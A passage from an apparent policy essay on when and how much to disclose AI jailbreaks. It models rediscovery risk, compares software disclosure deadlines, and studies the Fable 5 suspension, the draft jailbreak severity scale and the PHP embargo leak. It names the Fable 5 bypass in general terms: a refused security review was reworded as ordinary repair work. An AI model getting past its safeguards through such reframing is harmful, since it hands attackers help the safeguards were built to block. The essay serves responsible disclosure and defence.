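Finally, criminals may already know about the weakness when the researcher finds it. If there is a 20% chance of that, expected use in the 1% example rises from 4 days to about 9, because criminals who already know can use the jailbreak for all 30 days. Searching the forums before setting a date can therefore change the answer substantially.

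### How likely is rediscovery?

Nobody seems to have measured λ for jailbreaks, so the best figures come from software flaws. CyberScoop reports on a study by the think tank RAND of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years. The one-year figure works out at less than 0.02% a day. At that rate, attackers would get less than one day's use of a flaw, on average, during a 90-day silence.

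Estimates from publicly reported bugs were higher. In one large collection, someone else independently found 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. For Android phones, the share was about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90, or roughly 0.25% a day. At that rate, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days would give other finders about 9 days to use it, on average across all flaws.

Neither kind of estimate can include discoveries that attackers kept secret, so the true rates could be higher. The RAND figures also suggest that λ isn't constant. If 5.7% a year had continued for 14 years, outsiders would have found 56% of the flaws, not 40%. Outsiders probably find the easy flaws early, while others stay hidden for a very long time.

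AI has made these older rates a poor guide. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Bagnall (2026) estimates that maybe a third of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. He doesn't say how far apart the reports come. If the duplicates all arrived within 90 days, λ would be about 0.45% a day, and a 90-day silence would allow 16 days of use, about 25 times as many as at RAND's rate. One developer's impression of one program is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also describes a rising rate of rediscovery for flaws the company reports to others.

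Jailbreaks could be easier to rediscover than software flaws, because anyone with an account can look for them and many hobbyists do. But a method that takes specialised research may be much harder for criminals to find, since forum communities seldom do such research. As a guess, λ might be several per cent a day for a new wording of a familiar role-play trick and far below 1 per cent a day for a method that needs thousands of automated attempts.

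The developer can improve on that guess by counting duplicate reports. If 10 of its last 40 jailbreak reports were followed within 30 days by a second report of the same jailbreak, λ for similar jailbreaks would be around 1% a day. This count covers only people who report what they find, and criminals may rediscover jailbreaks faster or more slowly.

Hints also raise λ. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before a patch was public, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Suppose a researcher hints at a jailbreak on social media on day 10 of a 30-day wait, and λ rises from 1% to 5%. Expected use before the fix rises from about 4 days to 9. Researchers who want an embargo to work should therefore not even announce that a flaw exists.

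### Where the 90-day deadline comes from

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software. It gave companies 90 days before it published the flaws it found, and Google (2015) extended that approach to the rest of the company. Yahoo also used 90 days, while ZDI, a programme that buys reports of flaws, used 120. Google argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so advanced attackers often already know about a serious flaw when a defender finds it. This is a good reason to have a deadline, but it doesn't show that 90 days is the right length.

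Economists have treated the deadline as an incentive for companies to patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how the protected period before publication affects the speed and quality of a company's patch. A company pays for the patch but bears only part of the losses when attackers harm its users, so without pressure it tends to patch more slowly than is best for everyone. A shorter protected period can correct that. This argument supports setting a deadline even when the researcher would prefer never to publish, since the company only has to believe that publication will follow.

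*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models disclosure as a game between software companies, their users and a hacker. In the model, disclosure means releasing an update, which reveals the flaw to anyone who studies it. Users then decide whether installing the update is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is hard, the hacker may learn from the update about a flaw he would never have found. If AI makes searching easier, the model favours disclosure in more cases than before.

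Two organisations shortened their deadlines in November 2026 for this sort of reason. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish after exactly 90 days and then move to 60 and 30. Anthropic set new deadlines for the flaws it finds in other people's software. Neither policy was written for jailbreaks, but the model shows what a shorter wait could gain if developers used all the time they had:

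| Deadline | Policy | Expected use at 1% a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Project Zero, until February 2027 | 31 days |
| 60 days | Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 15 days |
| 45 days | Anthropic, for less severe flaws reported from January 2027 | 9 days |
| 30 days | Anthropic, for high and critical flaws reported from January 2027; Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 4 days |

Project Zero is moving gradually because the companies it most often reports to warned that an immediate change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also said an extreme deadline could lead them to prioritize Project Zero's reports over more severe ones from other people, or to stop trying to meet deadlines at all.

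Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity shouldn't affect its disclosure date, because attackers are no more likely to find a severe flaw than a mild one. Anthropic's policy, however, gives companies less time to fix severe flaws. The timing model supports Silvanovich's point about discovery, but Anthropic's approach makes sense if engineers can't fix everything at once, because a shorter deadline gives them a reason to fix severe flaws first.

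### How soon attackers use software flaws

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security business Mandiant, estimates the average time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, meaning that attacks started, on average, a week before the patch came out. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

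Figures from another security company, VulnCheck, suggest that attacks begin much later. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited*, reports that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 the year before. Attackers used about 23% of the flaws on or before the day of disclosure.

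These results can both be right. Mandiant counts from the patch and VulnCheck counts from disclosure, which may happen on different days. A few flaws that attackers exploited long before anyone else noticed can also pull an average below zero, even when most attacks come after publication. If attackers first used five flaws at −400, 0, 80, 120 and 165 days, the average would be −7 days and the median would be 80.

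Both figures also leave out flaws that nobody attacks. VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3%, about the usual rate. So the negative average shows that secrecy sometimes fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often secrecy works.

Attackers could adopt a jailbreak faster than these numbers suggest. An attacker who reads about a software flaw usually has to write a program to exploit it, while a published jailbreak may be ready to paste. But the developer of a hosted model may be able to fix the jailbreak sooner.

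### Where AI models differ from software

#### Hosted models

A software patch protects only people who install it, and it can show attackers the flaw it fixes. Silvanovich says attackers with AI can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Project Zero has therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for people to install a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it shares full technical details, down from 45.

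When a developer fixes a hosted model, attackers never receive the new code, although they can see that an old prompt has stopped working. The fix also reaches everyone at once, so researchers mostly don't need to wait long after it before disclosing the technique, provided it doesn't work elsewhere.

The Fable 5 case shows how quickly a developer can make such a fix. Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and this jailbreak led to the model's suspension on 12 June 2026. By 30 June, 18 days later, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

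If the model had stayed online without a fix for those 18 days, expected criminal use would have been between 1.5 days at 1% a day and 6 days at 5%. Suspending the model prevented that use but also cut off every honest user. The security gain was probably small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison.

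#### Several developers with the same weakness

A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on a competitor's. When the first developer fixes it, the other developers' models are still exposed, and criminals who read a public announcement of the fix learn what to try on them. For a shared weakness, T is therefore the time until the last important developer has a fix.

Telling more developers also creates more chances of a leak. Suppose criminals have a 1% daily chance of finding a jailbreak themselves, and each of five developers adds a 0.2% daily chance of leaking it. The total daily chance that criminals get the jailbreak, λ, doubles to 2%, and the time they can be expected to use it during a 30-day wait rises from about 4 days to 7. This adds harm, but usually less than leaving four developers unaware would.

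#### Open-weight models

Downloaded copies never get a fix, so silence can only postpone criminal use, by an average of 1/λ. This is 100 days if λ is 1% a day and 20 days if it is 5%. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, for example to remove the weakness from the next version or to strengthen the systems that criminals would attack with the model's help.

### When publication favours defenders

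*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Publication does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to apply it. It does more good if defenders didn't already know, if it brings more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and is easy to spread.

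The people who gain most from a publication are those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone." Many forum members fall in that zone when the publication contains a ready-made prompt, but few do when it is a difficult paper without code. However, someone may later turn the paper into an easy-to-use tool.

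Disclosing a software flaw is often the better choice because companies can write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple and complete fix short of giving up master keys, so someone would have had to change the locks building by building.

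Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They wrote before ChatGPT, and their main examples were machine-written text and cloned voices, which exploit ordinary human trust, such as an employee's trust in a boss's voice, that no software update can fix. A jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software flaw, because one company can block it for everyone. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like the master key, because nobody can block it on every copy. A limit in banks' detection systems may be like either, depending on whether one supplier can update every bank's system or each bank has to replace its own.

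They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team will soon publish the same thing. A researcher should ask what the whole field should do. Otherwise, ten teams with the same jailbreak could each publish early because they expect another team to do so. When estimating λ, a researcher should therefore count discovery by criminals but not by other researchers, who can be asked to join the embargo.

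### Three positions on timing

#### Publish immediately

Some open-source maintainers no longer trust embargoes. Contributors to the mailing-list discussion that Bagnall joined argued that everyone should treat a flaw found with a language model as already public, because someone else with a similar model will find it too. If that is right, secrecy keeps defenders uninformed and does little to stop attackers. Immediate publication also gives a slow developer a strong reason to act.

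Bagnall acknowledges that language models also make it easier to turn an announcement or a patch into a working attack, so there is still a good reason to coordinate fixes. An attacker who could have found a flaw may not have been looking for it until someone announced it.

Another problem with jailbreaks is that their victims may not be able to protect themselves by switching off the model. People who run vulnerable software can switch it off when they read a warning, but the victim of a phishing email written with a jailbroken model may never have used that model.

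Immediate publication is a poor default, but it is reasonable once criminals are sharing the jailbreak, because an embargo then has little left to protect. Supporters of immediate publication could also argue that the researcher can publish a warning without the method. This argument is weaker, because withholding the method protects less than it used to if AI agents can work out the jailbreak from a rumour.

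#### Set a fixed deadline

A deadline protects against a developer who does nothing. Suppose a developer would take 200 days to fix a jailbreak if left alone, and λ is 1% a day. If the researcher stays silent, criminals can use the jailbreak for about 114 days. If the researcher publishes on day 30, criminals notice three days later, and the developer finishes the fix on day 40, criminals can use it for about 12 days. The benefit could be larger if the deadline leads the developer to finish before day 30.

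Deadlines also reduce the need for researchers to negotiate with companies. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich says that negotiating over each one, including whether a fix is good enough, is becoming unmanageable. Under the new policy, the team will still track whether companies have fixed the flaws, but that won't affect the publication date.

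A disclosure deadline can still arrive before anyone has a fix, and publishing then gives criminals a working method for no benefit. This is a serious problem for jailbreaks because blocking one wording may leave the general method intact. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Researchers can allow narrow exceptions to a disclosure deadline. Project Zero made them for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, and Anthropic will negotiate when a fix requires changes to critical infrastructure or to a technical standard. Too many exceptions would remove the pressure that makes a deadline useful, so researchers should write down in advance what would justify one. A developer that says it is still working on a fix should get an exception only if it can show progress.

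#### Withhold indefinitely

Some knowledge helps attackers much more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, whose design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A jailbreak might be similar if it reliably gets a model to give dangerous help, works on models that nobody can withdraw, and would take criminals years to find. Publishing it could do a lot of harm without leading to a fix.

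But someone else can find a weakness that a researcher is keeping secret without the researcher noticing. Even at the older Android rediscovery rate of 0.25% a day, there is a 60% chance that this happens within a year. Secrecy also means that outsiders go on trusting a safeguard the researcher knows is weak, and that other researchers can't check whether the claimed danger is real.

A researcher who favours withholding a weakness from the public can still tell the developer and selected defenders, watch for signs that others have found it, and reconsider at fixed intervals. These steps answer much of the objection to withholding, although the public still has to trust a small group to decide. Withholding is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary decision that the researcher has to renew. It is hard to justify when the developer could fix the weakness but prefers not to.

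### What to do in four common cases

The dates below are starting points. No study has tested which deadline works best for jailbreaks.

#### Criminals are already sharing it

The researcher should tell the developer immediately and send the evidence, including dates and the model version. Anthropic has a seven-day deadline for software flaws that attackers are already using, and a week is a sensible starting point here too. The developer may be able to block a jailbreak of a hosted model in that time, and staying silent longer mostly benefits people who already have the jailbreak.

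Researchers should check whether the forum has the same jailbreak, not just the same general idea, and how many people have it. If three members of a closed forum have a working method, publishing the full prompt could still give it to thousands of others, so a warning after a week doesn't have to include the prompt.

#### Nobody seems to know it, and the developer can fix it

A private report with a 30-day deadline is a good default. Some developers have channels for this, such as the programme Anthropic announced for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The researcher should agree on the date in writing, avoid public hints, and search the forums again each week. If the jailbreak turns up there, the seven-day deadline should replace the 30-day one.

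When the developer says it has a fix, the researcher should repeat the original test many times and try a few rewordings. If none of these attempts works, the researcher can publish within days, since users don't have to install a patch. If the developer asks for 15 more days, the extension adds about 5 expected days of criminal use if criminals have a 1% chance of learning of the weakness each day, or 13 if the chance is 5%. That may be acceptable if the developer is testing a real fix, but not if it hasn't started on one.

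#### Nobody seems to know it, but several models share it

The researcher should give all the affected developers the same information on the same day and ask them to keep it confidential until a common date. A wait of 30 to 45 days is reasonable. If a developer doesn't answer, the researcher can ask an outside coordinator for help. For software flaws, Anthropic aims to do this after 15 days without a reply.

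The decision is hardest when most developers finish early and one is slow. Suppose four have a fix by day 10, the fifth expects to need 60 days, and λ, the chance that criminals find the weakness on their own, is 2% a day. Waiting until day 60 to publish gives criminals about 25 expected days of use on the fifth developer's model. Publishing on day 30 reduces that to 16 if the fifth developer then finishes by day 40. Early publication reduces criminal use only if it leads the fifth developer to finish by about day 49. If the developer can't move that fast, the researcher should extend the embargo or publish without the method.

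#### Nobody can fix it

If the weakness is in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the researcher should base the disclosure date on what defenders can do before then. The model's developer can remove the weakness from the next version, and companies that use the model can add filters or switch to another model. If the weakness is a limit on detection, a bank might need a month to add a second identity check. If defenders can do nothing useful before publication, waiting delays the harm without reducing it.

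The researcher can publish a general warning once those defences are ready and keep the working method private. It makes sense to review that decision every three months, and sooner if a similar method appears on a forum or in another paper. If the method has become easy to find, keeping it secret no longer protects many people. If there is no sign of it elsewhere and publishing the details still wouldn't help defenders, the researcher should keep them private for another three months.

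## Choosing whom to tell and how much to publish

The disclosure date matters less if the wrong people hear about a weakness first, or if the first report contains too little detail to judge it. Both problems arose in June 2026, when a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that governments, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had also started keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreak attempts.

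Claims of success came quickly. A forum member announced a jailbreak on 10 June, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports from Amazon and another researcher within days of the release. Amazon's report had the largest effect because it reached the US government. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

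On the afternoon of 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

#### The two sides

According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the adversaries would gain anything. Anthropic said they wouldn't, because weaker models could do the same work. It also said the order gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

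Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, left out the most worrying output of the demonstration it described. It reported only that the demonstration had found a few minor flaws, all already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw. Weaker models could write that code too, so Anthropic's argument still held.

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the researchers' paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave three Claude models code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into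 scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris called this valuable defensive work and said it wasn't a bypass. That slightly overstates the case, since the model refused a request and then gave much the same help when the wording changed. Her stronger point is that the help was routine. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper, although she said the company wasn't paying her, according to a report in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

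Dozens of security experts agreed with Anthropic about the other models and signed an open letter against the restrictions. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on AI models might sometimes be justified, but said the government needed clear and consistent rules for imposing them.

#### The fix and its cost

Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. Tom's Hardware reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the classifier Anthropic trained to block Amazon's technique. Blocked requests now go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

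Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this happened, because the classifier also interrupts routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges the extra false alarms but gives no rate for them, so it is hard to tell whether the fix did more good than harm. The classifier's success rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique, not to rewordings or new methods.

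It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government. Either way, the officials could block the model but not repair it, and they acted before anyone had publicly compared it with other models. A report that included that comparison would have given them a better basis for deciding.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the dispute was about severity, which the industry had no common way to measure. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because nobody can fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, organisations need a shared severity scale to decide what to deal with first. CVSS is the scale security teams use for software flaws.

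After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give the same help | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts |
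| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

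The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. The assessor can raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the output is especially dangerous, the weakness will take a long time to fix, or the weakness combines with other known ones.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was publicly disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

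By this standard, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0, because weaker models gave the same help. Anthropic has an interest in that result, since it drafted the scale after losing its newest product for 18 days. The scale also compares models with one another, so if two companies release equally dangerous models, a jailbreak of either could score zero because attackers can use the other. Such a score makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is little help in judging whether the models are safe.

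#### An invented case

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to write attacks on one type of office printer. The attacks save a specialist some time, and the jailbreak usually works on the second try. The example uses a range of 0 to 4 for every criterion to keep the arithmetic simple, so the totals don't correspond to official CJS levels.

| Criterion | Only the researcher has it | A few closed-forum members have a working copy | The full prompt is on an open forum |
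|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **6** | **8** | **10** |

Forum evidence changes only one row here, but it raises the total by two-thirds. The evidence has to be about this jailbreak, so a general thread about role-play shouldn't change the score unless readers could easily derive the working prompt from it.

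A lack of forum discussion doesn't mean a method should score zero for discoverability. A trick that takes an afternoon to find is easy to discover, even if the only person who has found it keeps it secret. Kahn (2026) describes the Fable 5 technique as three simple words, so it would have deserved a high discoverability score before anyone outside Amazon had heard of it. In such cases, a researcher should base the score on how hard the method would be for someone else to find.

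Other forum posts can affect the remaining rows. If a seller builds the jailbreak into a service with a simple menu, weaponization becomes easier. If members show that a free model writes the same printer attacks, capability gain falls to zero.

The researcher's own paper can also change the score. Publishing the full prompt before a fix would move this case from the first column to the last, so the researcher should score the case both as it is now and as it would be after publication.

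Adding the scores can produce odd rankings. On the invented ranges, an easy public jailbreak with little capability gain could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13, while a secret jailbreak that gives expert-level help could score 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 8. Assessors can correct this by raising the second score, but they then have to rely on their own judgement, which the scale was supposed to make consistent.

The scale also leaves out much of what fraud communities want. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so a face swap that fools a bank needs a different assessment. The scale also excludes getting a model to reveal its system prompt, and Anthropic publishes those prompts itself. The part of the 10 June forum claim about the system prompt was therefore less alarming than the part about the restrictions.

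*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bounty company 0DIN, describes the company's own scale, which scores a technique from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies it affects, how many subjects it works for, and how dangerous the answers are. The CJS draft has no separate criterion for how many models and companies are affected, although this largely determines how many developers a researcher has to tell.

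### Who should receive the report

The developer of the affected model is normally the right first contact, because it can test the report and change the safeguards. The others are useful in narrower circumstances:

| Recipient | Reason to tell them | Main risk | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developer | It can fix a hosted model | It may play down the problem or delay | The full method and test records |
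| Other developers | Their models may share the weakness | Each extra recipient could leak it | The full method, if the weakness is likely to affect them |
| Government | It can test claims and press a slow developer | It may restrict a model on thin evidence | Test results, a comparison with other models, and the method if its experts will repeat the test |
| Bounty programme | It offers a reward and a ready-made channel | Its rules may exclude the weakness or limit publication | Whatever its rules require |
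| Public | People can protect themselves and judge the developer | Criminals read it too | A warning and any useful protection |

A developer may share a private report with others. Anthropic, for example, has promised to notify government counterparts about significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards with them for testing, and give them its threat intelligence before publication. Researchers who are concerned about where their method goes should ask the developer who else will see it before sending a report.

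Researchers can easily tell too few developers. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, points out that flaws can transfer between AI systems. If other companies' terms allow it, a researcher can try the jailbreak on their models to find out who needs to know. If they don't, the researcher can send those companies a general description and offer the method to any that think they are affected.

Governments are most useful when a weakness could cause severe harm or the developer is ignoring it. A technical body such as CAISI is a better first contact than a minister, because its staff can repeat the test. Moussouris notes that the White House launched a federal vulnerability clearinghouse in July 2026 to check findings and prioritize repairs. It covers open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it isn't an obvious place to report a chatbot that helps romance fraudsters.

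Bounty programmes can also be narrow. Anthropic's programme on HackerOne accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, so a researcher who finds a different kind of weakness may need another contact. Anthropic is also setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. Anyone who plans to publish should read the programme's rules first, since accepting a reward could mean agreeing to conditions on when they can publish.

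Researchers who find a limit in a detection tool need to tell a different set of people. For example, if a fake face gets past a bank's identity check, they should first tell the company that supplies the check, then the banks that use it.

### Legal protection and the 2025 proposals

Someone testing safeguards sends a model forbidden requests, often many times, which can look just like misuse and may also break the company's terms of use. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that these terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that interpreting them broadly can discourage people from looking for flaws.

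One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) makes this one of its main proposals. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for similar protection for people who study online platforms, describes the paper's 34 authors as experts in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy.

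Longpre and colleagues also proposed a standard flaw report and a shared system for coordinating disclosure among developers. The Stanford summary describes a form based on software security reports, with some automatically filled fields and some optional ones. The form should make flaws easier to reproduce and rank by urgency. A jailbreak report should also include the full test record and a comparison with weaker models, which would have been particularly useful in June 2026.

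These proposals would help most early on, when a researcher is deciding whether a test is safe to run and where to send the result. They would do less to settle disagreements about how serious the result is, because two people can fill in the same form and still set different thresholds for what counts as serious.

A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose model the researcher tests. It also may not cover a researcher who buys access to a criminal wrapper, since the account behind the wrapper could be stolen. Researchers should therefore get written permission where they can, test on their own accounts, and stop once they can show that the weakness is real.

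### How much detail to publish

A publication can include anything from a bare warning to a prompt that readers can paste:

| What is published | What defenders get | What reviewers get | What criminals get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists in a named model | A reason to add other checks | Almost nothing to assess | A target worth searching |
| The general kind of method | Ideas for finding related weaknesses | A comparison with earlier research | A direction, and sometimes enough to rebuild it |
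| Versions, test conditions and success rates | A way to tell whether they are exposed | Enough to judge whether the test was fair | A list of models to try first |
| Edited examples of the output | Evidence of the possible harm | Some evidence that the output was useful | Possibly part of the harmful help itself |
| The full method | Material for building and testing filters | The ability to repeat the result | A ready-made tool wherever it still works |

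For most jailbreaks of hosted models, it is enough to publish the model versions, test conditions and success rates once there is a fix. These details let outsiders judge the claim without giving them the prompt. The full method can be published later if the fix also blocks reworded versions of the prompt, other models aren't vulnerable, and researchers would learn something from it.

When a method is very simple, even a general description may reveal all of it. The Fable 5 technique was to ask for repairs instead of a review, and a reader who knows that has most of what they need to use it. Within three days of the suspension, Moussouris and the press had published the wording too. This did little immediate harm because Fable 5 was offline, but it would have been riskier if the model had still been running. With a method this simple, the researcher has to choose between warning that a weakness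 exists without describing the method and, in effect, publishing it in full.

Reviewers can be shown more than the public. Moussouris read the paper, checked what the researchers had done, and published her opinion while the paper stayed confidential. A journal or conference could do the same with two or three reviewers who agree to keep the prompt private. Preferably, the affected company wouldn't choose the reviewers, and they should be free to disagree publicly with the authors.

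Defenders may also need a way to check their own systems before they need an explanation. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, found a serious flaw in the website software WordPress. When WordPress fixed the flaw on 17 July 2026, Searchlight Cyber published an advisory and a tool that let site owners check whether they were exposed. Its customers had received a warning and temporary protections two days earlier, and it explained the technical details in a separate article.

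Even so, attackers were using the flaw roughly 90 minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Anyone could study the patch, so withholding an explanation can't have given site owners much more time. It could gain more time with a hosted model, whose fix stays on the developer's servers.

### How the PHP embargo failed

An embargo can fail even when everyone has a good reason to keep it. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, leaked a day before the fixes were ready. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a website's server without a password.

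The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the vulnerabilities to 2024, when a developer saw the first signs of it. The security team couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it at the time. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Three reports in two weeks were a strong sign that other people could find it too.

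The flaws then stayed secret for 70 days. Big web hosts and software distributors received the patches early so that they could protect as many sites as possible on the day of release. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes several failures on the same day. Screenshots of an anonymous post on a technology forum spread before the post disappeared. A picture of Calif's attack tool also leaked, and another security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The forum user hadn't agreed to keep anything secret and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, didn't know there were any restrictions.

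*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also accidentally published a video of its attack. People copied the video before Calif deleted it, and it helped others develop their own attacks. The PHP team watched several attempts that evening and found none that worked. The team couldn't release the fix immediately because it was still packaging it. It published the fix at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, about 23 hours after the leak and a day ahead of schedule.

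#### One company goes early

Early that day, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix to its own users without waiting for the others. This protected those users but gave attackers a copy of the fix to study while everyone else was still exposed. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, writes that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, cited reports of attacks as the reason, but Barnes finds those reports unconvincing.

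Some evidence suggests that attacks had begun. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the leak. That makes Lorenc's concern more reasonable, though it doesn't confirm the particular reports he relied on. If attacks had begun, every PHP user needed the fix, so the better response was to press for its immediate release to everyone.

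In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) takes a more favourable view of the embargo. He argues that it largely held and probably prevented many break-ins, since there was no initial wave of mass hacking. Arghire reports mass activity soon after the patches came out, but this is consistent with Whittaker's account if few of the attempts succeeded. Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. He thinks the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

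#### What to do differently

The rumours described the danger correctly, but much of the advice that came with them was wrong. Daubois found that the most widely repeated setting change addressed only one of the two flaws. None of the articles he read mentioned the temporary measure that the official advisory listed first for the other flaw. A researcher and developer can prepare for a leak by writing a short warning in advance, with the correct temporary protection, and agreeing on who would publish it.

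They should also put the date in writing. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so the two sides have to agree on one themselves. Everyone who receives the details should get the same date and instructions, including people who join late.

Telling people later also reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose 50 companies need a fix in advance and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it on any day. The chance of at least one leak is 78% if they all know for 30 days, but 14% if they know for three. Three days may be too short to install a complicated patch, but it could be enough for companies that only need to prepare a warning.

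If a jailbreak of a hosted model leaks, the developer can turn on a crude filter while it works on a better one. The developer should decide beforehand how many legitimate requests it will let the crude filter refuse.

### What to watch after publication

Researchers should start monitoring before they publish so that they can compare later posts with earlier ones. Four weeks of earlier posts about the same model and kind of jailbreak would show what normal discussion looks like. After publication, it makes sense to check daily for the first week, since a forum claim can appear within a day, and then weekly for the next three months to catch slower copying.

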